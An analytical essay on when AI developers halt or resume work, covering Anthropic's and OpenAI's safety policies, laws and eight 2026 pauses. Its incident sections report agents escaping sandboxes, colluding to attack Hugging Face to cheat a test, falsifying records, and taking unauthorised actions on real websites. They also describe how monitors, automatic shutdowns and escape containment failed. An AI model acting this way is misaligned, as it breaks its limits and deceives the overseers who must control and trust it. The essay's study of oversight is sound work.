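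Anthropic's first policy defined a catastrophe as roughly thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI defines severe harm at about the same level. Even the worst case for the email agent imagined earlier, $6 billion of damage, would be far below both companies' thresholds.

None of the thresholds in the table is a number of users or connected accounts, or a rate of incidents. If the model's abilities stayed the same, a developer could give its agent ten times as many users and let it act without approval, and none of the capability thresholds would require anyone to reconsider.

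Anthropic comes close to covering these matters in one row of version 3.4, under the heading "Capability or usage threshold". The row applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. Reliance, access and autonomy are three of the things that change when a company expands an agent. But the row concerns sabotage that would make a later global catastrophe substantially more likely, and Anthropic expects it to apply first to systems inside AI companies. The row sets no number for any of the three. When a system meets the description, Anthropic plans to publish a report on the system's abilities, its monitoring and the overall risk. The report would help outsiders judge the danger, but the company doesn't have to remove any access.

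Anthropic's provisions for withdrawing a running system have become weaker. Under version 1.0 of its policy, the company would have stopped sales to new customers, and version 2.2 allowed for replacing the model. In version 3.4, Anthropic promises to delay deployment but includes no procedure for recalling a model that customers are using. It does write that it "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" even where the policy doesn't require it.

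A procedure also needs a technical means of stopping the agent, and often there isn't one. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) examined about 1,400 incidents in which AI had caused harm. Two language models from different laboratories classified the incidents independently under rules fixed in advance. Of the 1,213 incidents that remained after screening, roughly 80% involved no stop. Where someone could have stopped the system but nobody did, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional authority for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical capacity for physical harms and incidents involving agents.

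Incident reports can leave out quiet shutdowns, so the 80% may be too high, but the finding about agents is still a useful warning for anyone writing a stopping condition. Several parties share control of an agent, including the developer, the cloud provider and the customer whose login it uses, and halting it in one place may leave it running in another. A capable agent may also find a way around the halt. Perez contrasts this with an escalator, where anyone can see the danger and press the button. Even that can fail. In February 2026, riders at a station near Boston walked past a man trapped in an escalator for more than twenty minutes without pressing the button.

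### OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement

Outsiders may be unable to tell when a model has crossed a threshold, even if a company's framework names it. OpenAI, for example, sets its Critical level for AI self-improvement at either an agent that does research better than the best human scientists, or a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

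Both of OpenAI's triggers come late. The first requires a model that already outperforms the people who would have to check its work. The second requires progress at five times the 2024 rate for "several months". If that means six months, the company would make the equivalent of two and a half years of progress at the 2024 rate before the second trigger was confirmed, and more if the pace had been rising beforehand. Anthropic's threshold for the pace of progress is lower, at a doubling.

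It is also unclear how anyone would measure whether a model had reached OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. OpenAI doesn't define a generation of improvement precisely enough to compare two releases, and it names no test for superhuman research. Its system card for GPT-5.5 lists outside evaluators for biology and cybersecurity, but none for self-improvement. Two honest observers with the same data could disagree about whether a model had reached the Critical level, and OpenAI would make that decision.

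OpenAI's policy also allows it to lower its own requirements if another leading developer releases a comparable system "without instituting comparable safeguards". To do so, OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly, remain more protective than the other developer, and conclude that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. These conditions do limit OpenAI, especially the public acknowledgement. But OpenAI assesses the overall risk itself, and being more protective than the least careful competitor is a low standard.

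A late threshold is unlikely to halt a company over a false alarm, since a fivefold speed-up that lasted for months would be hard to dismiss as noise. But the rule is meant to ensure that safeguards are ready before the model becomes dangerous, so a developer would also need an earlier warning.

### What changed as the thresholds came closer

Anthropic's policy has the longest public record of revisions, and several of them came shortly before a threshold would have mattered.

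Anthropic first rewrote its policy in October 2024. In its account of a year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run others without some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that these lapses had created no more than minimal risk. The new version allowed six months between tests instead of three. It also dropped the requirement for a sixfold safety margin, because the company didn't think anyone could yet predict abilities precisely enough to set one. The revised rule was harder for an outsider to check, although a developer should correct an unworkable rule and Anthropic disclosed its lapses voluntarily.

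In 2023 Anthropic promised to define the tests for Level 4 before it first trained a Level 3 model. It withdrew the promise on 31 March 2025, less than two months before it activated Level 3 protections. It said that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat groups, and that it made more sense to review the whole list whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

Version 2.2 kept part of the promise by naming two abilities beyond Level 3 and committing Anthropic to describe the safeguards for each before training a model that reached it. But the original schedule had required the company to decide one level in advance what would be too dangerous. In May 2025, the month it activated the Level 3 safeguards, Anthropic also narrowed the security standard for that level so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. The company argued that the main danger at that level came from large numbers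 of users getting around the safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model.

By February 2026, the difficulty had moved to a threshold for AI research, which version 2.2 defined as the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but wrote that confidently ruling it out was becoming harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, which covered much of what Anthropic would have had to do if the model had reached the threshold. Two weeks later, on 24 February, Anthropic replaced the entire system with version 3.0.

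Under the old policy, Anthropic had to treat a threshold as crossed unless it could show otherwise. The change came just as it was becoming difficult to show that a threshold hadn't been crossed. The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic rewrote the policy to avoid its own rule, because a rewrite of that size takes longer than two weeks and the company gave reasons for it that don't depend on Opus 4.6.

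### The threshold Anthropic met in November 2026

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's new policy treats AI research as automated if either of two conditions is met. The first is that models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The second is that the company observes or expects AI progress at twice the rate it would see without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest rate it has ever sustained without such help. The second condition also requires that automation plausibly account for much of the doubling and that the trend seem likely to accelerate further.

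Anthropic also changed this definition on 8 July 2026. It specified that the threshold wouldn't be met if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. The company wanted the threshold to capture the start of runaway self-improvement and admitted that this had "proven difficult to operationalize".

Anthropic's August risk report covers 15 July, a week later. In it, Anthropic wrote that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of Anthropic's report. Most of the relevant researchers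 at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by 15 July.

No measurement of AI progress is exact enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. When a measurement is that close to the threshold, the result depends on whether the policy requires Anthropic to assume the threshold has been crossed. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required this, but version 3.4 doesn't.

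On 10 November Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the system card assesses a single model, while the filing concerns the direction of the company's research.

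Relying on expectation has an advantage, because a rule that waits for proof could trigger too late. Test scores reflect progress only after the research behind it is finished, and Anthropic acknowledged in an earlier version of the filing that it had missed one acceleration until after it happened. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. Zinner points out that Anthropic didn't specify in the filing which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when.

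Meeting the threshold did not commit Anthropic to stopping. Its plan for this point is to do ambitious security research, keep central logs of all important AI development work and use AI to search them for problems, test Claude's alignment systematically, and attack its own safeguards more effectively than outside bounty hunters do. It must also report on all of this and have at least one independent expert review the reporting.

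Anthropic had started some of this work long before it crossed the threshold. It launched the security projects by April. In October, it marked the goal for attacking its own safeguards as complete, after an automated system had matched or beaten the best human submission in all 24 comparisons with the company's bug bounties. A careful developer should prepare early, but this also means that crossing the threshold changed less than the word "threshold" suggests. In the filing, the company says only that it is "evaluating the implications".

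Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had stricter requirements for the nearest equivalent threshold, a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. Before training or deploying such a model, Anthropic would have needed, at a minimum, security good enough to stop a state from stealing it. Version 3.4 recommends roughly that level of security for the industry, while Anthropic itself plans to do research towards unprecedented security.

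The November decision might also make the remaining duties to delay relevant. The duty for a company in the lead covers a highly capable model that Anthropic has developed "or will imminently develop", which could describe the future models in its forecast. That duty applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up.

### Whether a company should halt alone

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, published a personal defence of the company's rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy on the day it came out (*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, 2026). He expected some people to be upset that Anthropic was moving away from "hard commitments". He replied that the old policy had never bound the company as tightly as people thought, because Anthropic could always revise it and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar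 ones.

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, does contain a narrow warning of this kind. Anthropic wrote that it might loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, but only in consultation with governments. It added in a footnote that if other companies' language models posed a catastrophic risk, that didn't make it acceptable for Anthropic's to do so. Karnofsky is right that the company never gave up its freedom to change the policy, but readers in 2023 had good reason to think that ordinary competition wouldn't be enough to change it.

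Anthropic's main argument for version 3 is that a halt by one company could leave the world less safe. If a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the strongest models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

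How convincing this is depends on the type of harm. Imagine that a company withdraws an agent that causes 100 units of harm a year. Some share *s* of its work moves to rivals, whose agents cause *r* times as much harm for the same work. The harm that remains is

100 × s × r

If half the work moves to equally careful rivals, withdrawal halves the harm. If half moves to rivals that are twice as dangerous, the harm stays the same, and if all of it does, the harm doubles. A terrorist looking for help with a weapon will try every model until one cooperates, so *s* is close to 1 and a halt by one company achieves little. Anthropic's argument is strongest in this case. But an office that uses a browser agent to order supplies may go back to ordering by hand for a month. A halt by one company could therefore prevent much of the harm from the failures that early release is meant to teach developers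 about, and the argument for version 3 gives little reason not to promise such a halt.

A company that decides each case on its merits can avoid both pointless halts and reckless releases, but outsiders have to trust its judgement because they no longer have a rule to compare its conduct with. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a detailed critique of the rewrite, Mowshowitz expected the change to weaken Anthropic's commitments in practice. His main objection was that no gate stands between a finished model and its release. This is slightly too strong, since the Responsible Scaling Officer must approve relevant deployment decisions, but models do not have to pass a fixed test.

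Mowshowitz also worried about whether Anthropic would still be able to stop. In 2023 it had promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford a pause in training. The current policy no longer includes that promise, and Mowshowitz thinks a company needs to "hard commit to having the physical ability to pause or restrict". Since April 2026 the policy has stated that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but this doesn't address his concern that a company with customers, investors and data centres waiting may find a pause too expensive unless it has planned for one.

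Under version 3, unlike its predecessors, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months and promises to admit when it thinks a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its rivals' models are just as dangerous. METR could dispute the August report in public because Anthropic had shared the private version and a great deal of other data. Outsiders therefore have better evidence than before about whether Anthropic ought to stop, although its promise to do so is weaker.

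### What the law requires

Laws could supply the judge that company policies lack, and legislators have borrowed heavily from those policies. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the policies as a foundation for the EU AI Act and for new laws in California and New York. The American laws have mostly adopted the policies' publication requirements without their stopping conditions.

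| Rule | Publishing and reporting | Halting or withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Safety framework, model reports and serious incidents, sent to the EU's AI Office | Proceed only if risks are acceptable; otherwise restrict, withdraw or recall as necessary |
| California, SB 53 | Public safety framework; critical incidents within 15 days | No separate duty, but developers must follow their own frameworks |
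| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Public safety framework; critical incidents within 72 hours | No power to order a halt |
| Illinois, SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 | No power to order a halt |

Of the four rules, only the EU's gives an outside body the power to remove a model from the market. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but developers who sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories set their own acceptable level of risk in advance. The EU rule covers large-scale risks, though, so it probably would not apply to an agent that occasionally deletes a mailbox.

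Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements to stop in only seven. None of them fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve, or when the system may run again. The AI Act, for example, requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems with a "stop" button or something similar, but doesn't specify who should press it or on what evidence.

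Perez found that US state laws impose duties to report, assess and disclose, but give nobody the power to interrupt a running system. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown. The federal government has no dedicated power to interrupt a system either. An executive order of June 2026 recognises the risks of agents but doesn't specify who may order a halt. When the government forced the withdrawal of two Anthropic models that month, it relied on export controls, which exist for a different purpose.

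Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says the company supported the state laws, but argues that AI is now advancing too quickly for transparency alone to be enough and that governments need a larger role.

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes under the law, and the state can fine it up to $1 million for a violation. If a company wrote a stopping condition for its agents into that framework, the state could fine it for continuing after the condition was met. Anthropic's promises to delay, however, are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as voluntary, and it uses a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law.

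## When developers paused and what made them resume, 2025 to 2026

Outsiders can work out roughly what makes a developer stop, even if it never wrote the condition down, by comparing the events after which it stopped with those after which it carried on. There was little such evidence in 2025. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company strengthened its safeguards, ran more tests and added security when its models approached its High threshold for biology in June 2025. In 2026, however, OpenAI and Anthropic halted or delayed some part of their work at least eight times.

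The companies made all these decisions themselves, including when to resume. In the table, pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and reinforcement learning is a later stage in which it practises tasks by trial and error.

| Episode in 2026 | Trigger | Trigger published before? | What stopped | How long | Changes or evidence reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, long-running model, reported in July | Misbehaviour that tests had missed | None known | Internal use of one model | Not disclosed | New safeguards, tested on past failures |
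| OpenAI, from late July | Break-in at Hugging Face | None known | Research runs with tools, reinforcement learning | Two weeks for models meant for release, until 28 August for the largest run | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring |
| OpenAI, Astra, August | Possible Critical hacking ability | Yes | Release, and work below a new security standard | 25 days until OpenAI judged the model ready for release | OpenAI's tests of the model and its safeguards |
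| Anthropic, summer | Unauthorised actions, one case in a security test | None known | Training of unreleased models | "Several weeks" | Automatic blocking, less internet access |
| OpenAI, September | An agent reached the internet during a test | None known | Training, evaluations and tool use of the strongest models | 6 to 11 days | Offline training, attacks on its own defences |
| Anthropic, October | Unintended actions on real websites | None known | Live internet access in internal evaluations | No end date reported | None reported |
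| Anthropic, November | Misuse filters not good enough | None known | General release of new frontier models | Open-ended | Filters must improve, level not given |
| Anthropic, November | Higher standard adopted, no incident | None known | Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks | Security and alignment must improve, level not given |

Five of the eight halts came after a company's own models misbehaved during testing or internal use. Only the Astra halt resulted from a threshold the company had published in advance.

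### Two separate pauses at OpenAI

Press coverage makes it easy to confuse OpenAI's summer and autumn halts. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running its strongest models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed the work piece by piece and decided what could safely resume. From late July, it also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models meant for release, and that pause had ended before OpenAI announced it on 18 August. *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) described the announcement as an "indefinite training halt", but the announcement was narrower than that.

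Harrison Dupré still had a point, because the largest planned training run remained on hold with no restart date. Mia Glaese, a safety lead at OpenAI, said the company was "very far from everything running back to normal". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted the largest run on 28 August but held back some smaller experiments.

In September, by contrast, OpenAI paused training because an agent that was supposed to be offline found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. This happened on 20 September, while OpenAI was testing the agent on an information-search task. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that this was the first unauthorised internet access OpenAI had disclosed since it announced its new security measures in August. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) counts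 the pause as the company's second in three months. Work resumed on 1 October, according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 in *OpenAI：在加强安全措施且断开互联网连接的情况下，恢复了前沿AI训练*.

### Each repair covered the last failure

OpenAI's three incident-driven halts are most informative when read in order, because each shows how well the previous repair held.

Before restoring access to its long-running model, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and reran them with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. In one missed case, the model tried without good reason to log in to other employees' machines. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every program it had permission to stop, but the command timed out.

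This is a sensible test, and few of the other restarts came with a test described in as much detail. But OpenAI did not publish a catch rate, and it acknowledged that a rerun doesn't always reproduce the original behaviour. The new monitor can pause a session, but the employee using the model then decides whether to continue. Because that employee usually wants the task finished, this setup is better at correcting false alarms than at enforcing a halt.

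The next failure, the Hugging Face break-in, came from evaluations that OpenAI's monitors weren't covering. The company had concentrated its monitoring on internal use and its most advanced training runs. It later estimated that its newer monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

In August, OpenAI extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol had access to tools. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models, and it relies partly on reading their written reasoning. Fortune (2026) pointed to research, some of it by Anthropic scientists, showing that this reasoning doesn't always reflect a model's real motives. OpenAI's chief scientist replied that the company had designed its training to reduce the chance that models would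 learn to hide their intentions.

In September, monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. If OpenAI's 30-minute rule for top-priority alerts applied, the run continued about two hours past the deadline.

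That was still far better than in July, when agents regained internet access on the 8th and OpenAI didn't begin stopping the evaluation until the 19th. The consequences were also milder, at least in the incident OpenAI described. Kahn notes that the research firm Transluce had found signs that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September, and that OpenAI had not addressed this.

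The sequence partly supports both sides of the argument about early release. OpenAI learned from each failure and noticed the next one sooner. But each repair dealt mainly with the weakness that had just appeared, and the next incident exposed another. A developer that resumes work once it has fixed the known fault will therefore probably resume too early.

OpenAI also became more willing to stop. In late May, staff saw an agent gain forbidden internet access, but the runs continued. In September, OpenAI stopped training, evaluations and tool use across its strongest models after a brief escape of the same general kind. The difference was the Hugging Face break-in, which happened between the two incidents.

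### The terms for resuming in September

In the statement that Condon quotes, OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Its technical report gave a more precise condition, under which training would stay paused until OpenAI had "validated that the gap is resolved" and done more red-teaming (attacking its own systems to find weaknesses).

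The technical version is the most specific restart condition in the eight episodes because it specifies both a repair and a kind of test. OpenAI also decided not to resume training the model that had escaped and planned a new run with better alignment training. Discarding part of a training run costs more than closing a security gap, so this decision suggests that the company was worried about the model as well as the security around it.

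The condition still had no clear threshold for resuming training, because OpenAI didn't specify how long the attackers would try, who they would be or how many successful attacks would keep it paused.

On 23 October, three weeks after work had resumed, OpenAI described its new defences in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. It had built offline environments for training and used its strongest models to attack them. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that should have been isolated. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had announced that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems.

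Red-teaming is meant to find such weaknesses, so the discoveries don't show that OpenAI resumed too soon. If it fixed the serious ones before 1 October, the process worked as promised; otherwise, it restarted before meeting its own condition. An outsider would need the date of each discovery and each repair to check.

News of the restart also came late. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported it only after OpenAI announced it on 23 October. For most of October, anyone relying on the September statements had reason to think the pause was still in force.

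### What METR could check

Outsiders came closest to the evidence after the Hugging Face break-in, when two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found in about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart took part in the exchange, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

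The agents were mostly trying to cheat on a test. Many had received tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI also found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. This made it more urgent to teach models to stop when a task can't be done, which OpenAI included in its alignment training.

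Agents had falsified some of the output in about 7% of the records, which affects how far the evidence for a restart can be trusted. These cases were small trials and easy to notice, and the investigators saw no sign that agents had altered the original records afterwards. But developers decide whether a model is safe partly by reading such records, so they need copies that the model can't influence.

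The investigation was unusually open. OpenAI invited the researchers back twice, first to answer their questions and then to give them fuller records after they pointed out gaps. The researchers took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their experiments. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the researchers say nothing important to their conclusions was missing except where they noted it.

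The outside investigators also acknowledge a conflict in their position, since companies might not let outsiders investigate the next incident if this report were too harsh. They say this influenced some of their judgements while drafting and editing, but they stand by their conclusions. Platformer points out that OpenAI did not have to publish so much detail, so the next investigation may depend on whether a company regards this one as a good experience.

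The scope of the investigation matters most for deciding when to resume. OpenAI and the investigators agreed to limit it to how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) lists what they did not examine, including the effectiveness of safeguards and OpenAI's plans for repairs. A safe restart depended on these. The investigators confirmed much of what had gone wrong, but nobody asked them to check whether it had been fixed. The report came out on 26 August, and OpenAI restarted its largest training run two days later.

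### Astra and the published threshold

OpenAI's decision to slow down Astra is the best evidence that a threshold written in advance can change what a company does. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model has Critical hacking ability if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. On 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule this out for Astra. The next day it announced a pause on any internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter security requirements.

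Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the framework. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, it may have been the first time a leading developer had slowed one of its own models over such a risk. OpenAI acted on doubt rather than proof, and no accident involving Astra had prompted the slowdown.

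The framework's strictest clause halts development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. It had little effect because OpenAI published a list of stricter controls within a day of reaching its conclusion, and Astra training that met them could continue. By 18 August, a significant number of Astra projects were still waiting to meet them.

On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in a single post that Astra had reached the Critical level and that its safeguards were good enough for release. Its evidence included a test in which Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also cited its test modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, in which Astra never attacked anything outside its task.

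These measurements are relevant, and OpenAI also initially limited the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. But the framework sets no minimum refusal rate. Although outsiders could see that Astra was safer than its predecessor on these tests, they couldn't tell whether a score of 80% would have prevented its release.

### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic's summer pause shows how hard it is for outsiders to know whether a developer has stopped. On 19 August, the day after OpenAI announced its slowdown, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its own guardrails prevented the behaviour that might require such a pause. Two weeks later, Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reported that Anthropic had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks.

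That pause followed two incidents reported in late July, one of them during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute. If Anthropic paused training soon after the incidents, training was still paused or had only recently resumed when Axios described the company's confidence in its guardrails. Anthropic may have meant the guardrails it had added since July, but readers in August had no way of knowing that.

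The company built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test and alerts a person. It also blocked most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. It had already started moving about 150 product engineers to security work in April, so not all of the effort was a response to the July incidents.

On 9 October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic judged the impact to be minimal, but that month it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

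In one of these incidents, in July, a Claude model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". A rule that halts work after a failure has no effect until somebody notices the failure. A stopping condition therefore needs a time limit for detection, or at least regular checks for unreported incidents.

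The two November decisions were different because Anthropic linked neither to a particular failure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. It had also postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei stressed that neither an incident nor a credible suspicion of one had caused the delay.

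Anthropic had disclosed earlier in November that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, but Amodei attributed the delay to a higher standard the company had recently set. He gave no measure of that standard. If training begins in January, outsiders will know that Anthropic considers its security and alignment good enough, but they will not know what changed.

The essay contains something like a general stopping condition. Amodei thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he believes AI can be built safely, and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This goes further than most statements by AI executives because he names a complete halt. But only a company's leaders can observe what they believe, and the same was true of OpenAI's confidence in Operator in 2025.

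### Agents already on sale

None of the eight halts took an agent away from customers already using it. OpenAI's employees temporarily lost access to its long-running model, which the company hadn't released to the public. Anthropic's pause on general release applied only to new models. The US government did force Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, but a withdrawal under export controls doesn't show what would make the company withdraw a model voluntarily.

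The Hugging Face break-in was the hardest test of this distinction. A model that OpenAI had never released was mainly responsible, but Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to customers, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. OpenAI stopped research and training but kept its products running. It reported that the incident had not affected customers' data or product availability.

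OpenAI had a reasonable defence for not withdrawing its commercial product. The agents had been running without that product's protections. When OpenAI later tested how readily models would attack surrounding systems, it found that adding ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could make them more than 100 times less likely to do so. It also believes, based on retrospective tests, that the product's safeguards would have prevented the break-in. If so, withdrawing the product would have hurt customers a great deal and made few people safer. But this evidence comes from OpenAI's own tests, which it designed after the break-in around a failure it already understood.

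OpenAI has since made its products able to stop individual tasks. It planned to release Astra with monitors that do this if the agent seems to be doing something unauthorised. In ChatGPT the user may then review the action and let the agent continue, but in software built by other developers the task ends. A company that releases such a product still needs a rule for what to do if the monitors have to intervene too often or miss something serious.

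The record shows what makes these companies interrupt their own research, but much less about when they would stop giving agents to the public. They may not have seen a public failure bad enough to test them. So far, developers that would withdraw a product after a serious incident have behaved the same as those that never would.

### How much the delays achieved

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that models AI progress, doubt that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay did much to postpone dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, estimates a median postponement of 2 to 3 days, or about 5% to 7% of the delay, although he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The main reason is that Anthropic continued its other research. Staff can keep improving their methods while the training run waits, so the model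 starts training later but benefits from what they have learned.

A delay can be useful even if capabilities arrive almost on schedule. Amodei's stated purpose was to improve security and alignment. Lifland's estimate of 2 to 3 days measures only how much later the danger arrives, so it could understate the value of spending six weeks on protecting a model from theft, which would leave the company better prepared.

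Amodei called the delay "very substantial", since American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) notes that both Anthropic and OpenAI have acknowledged the competitive disadvantage of slowing down. The pauses can be read as evidence that discretion works. Anthropic's written policy required a delay only in two narrow situations, and Amodei cited neither, so the company was more cautious than it had to be. OpenAI likewise paused its long-running model and much of its training, though no published rule required it to. These decisions count against the claim that developers will never stop unless someone forces them.

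LessWrong readers debated the pause on the day it was announced, in the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). One commenter pointed to other sacrifices Anthropic had made, such as moving researchers from capabilities work to safety work. Another wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining one generation of models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway, in which case the pause would have changed little. A third replied that after such a public statement, someone inside the company would probably expose a fake pause.

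The sceptic's question has no public answer yet, but embedded evaluators could provide one. Anthropic has begun working with these outside assessors, who have much the same access to its systems and staff as an employee. They could check whether the training run had really been due to start in November and what the company did with the time.

Even if the companies did lose something by pausing, that shows only that they were willing to stop on these occasions. Appearing careful also has commercial value. Nolan observed in September that the two companies seemed to be competing to show they were more attentive to safety, as both reportedly prepared to go public. In the same article Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses but asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions". A company can choose to pause when no rule requires it,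 but customers, rivals and governments can't plan around such choices, and a company under more financial pressure may choose differently.

Lifland's estimates are also a practical reason to prefer standing rules. Alongside the six-week delay, Anthropic announced that, as an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new model that "advances the frontier" for research into stronger ones. If the company kept this up as AI took over more of its research, Lifland expects the waits would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. The 14-day wait would achieve more than the six-week delay because it would apply to every new model. Outsiders could also check it more easily than a promise to improve alignment, although Anthropic would still decide which models count as advancing the frontier.

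## Limits on AI development proposed in late 2026

Between 22 November and 4 December 2026, senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic proposed limits that would apply to every leading developer, even if none of its models had just misbehaved. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told MIT Technology Review, "We must establish a stopping point," according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Most of the proposals concern how capable a model developers may build, with little about who may use it, but they still need the same six parts as any other stopping condition.

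### Pachocki's limit on pretraining loss

Pachocki's measure is pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text it has never seen, before the later stages of training. The calculation has four steps:

1. Software splits the unseen text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
2. At each position, the model gives a probability to every token that could come next.
3. The penalty for that position is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is 0 if p was 100%, 0.69 if it was 50% and 4.6 if it was 1%.
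4. The loss is the average penalty over the whole text.

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so researchers also call the loss "log-perplexity". OpenAI has tracked this measure privately since at least 2019. From GPT-3.5 onwards, the company has measured it on a sample of internal code that it keeps out of training. Pachocki (2026) published the results in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The last column below converts each loss into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave to the right token, assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as most researchers do.

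| Point on OpenAI's scale | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% |
| Models that began solving open mathematics problems | About 0.76 | 47% |
| Pachocki expects a further change in abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

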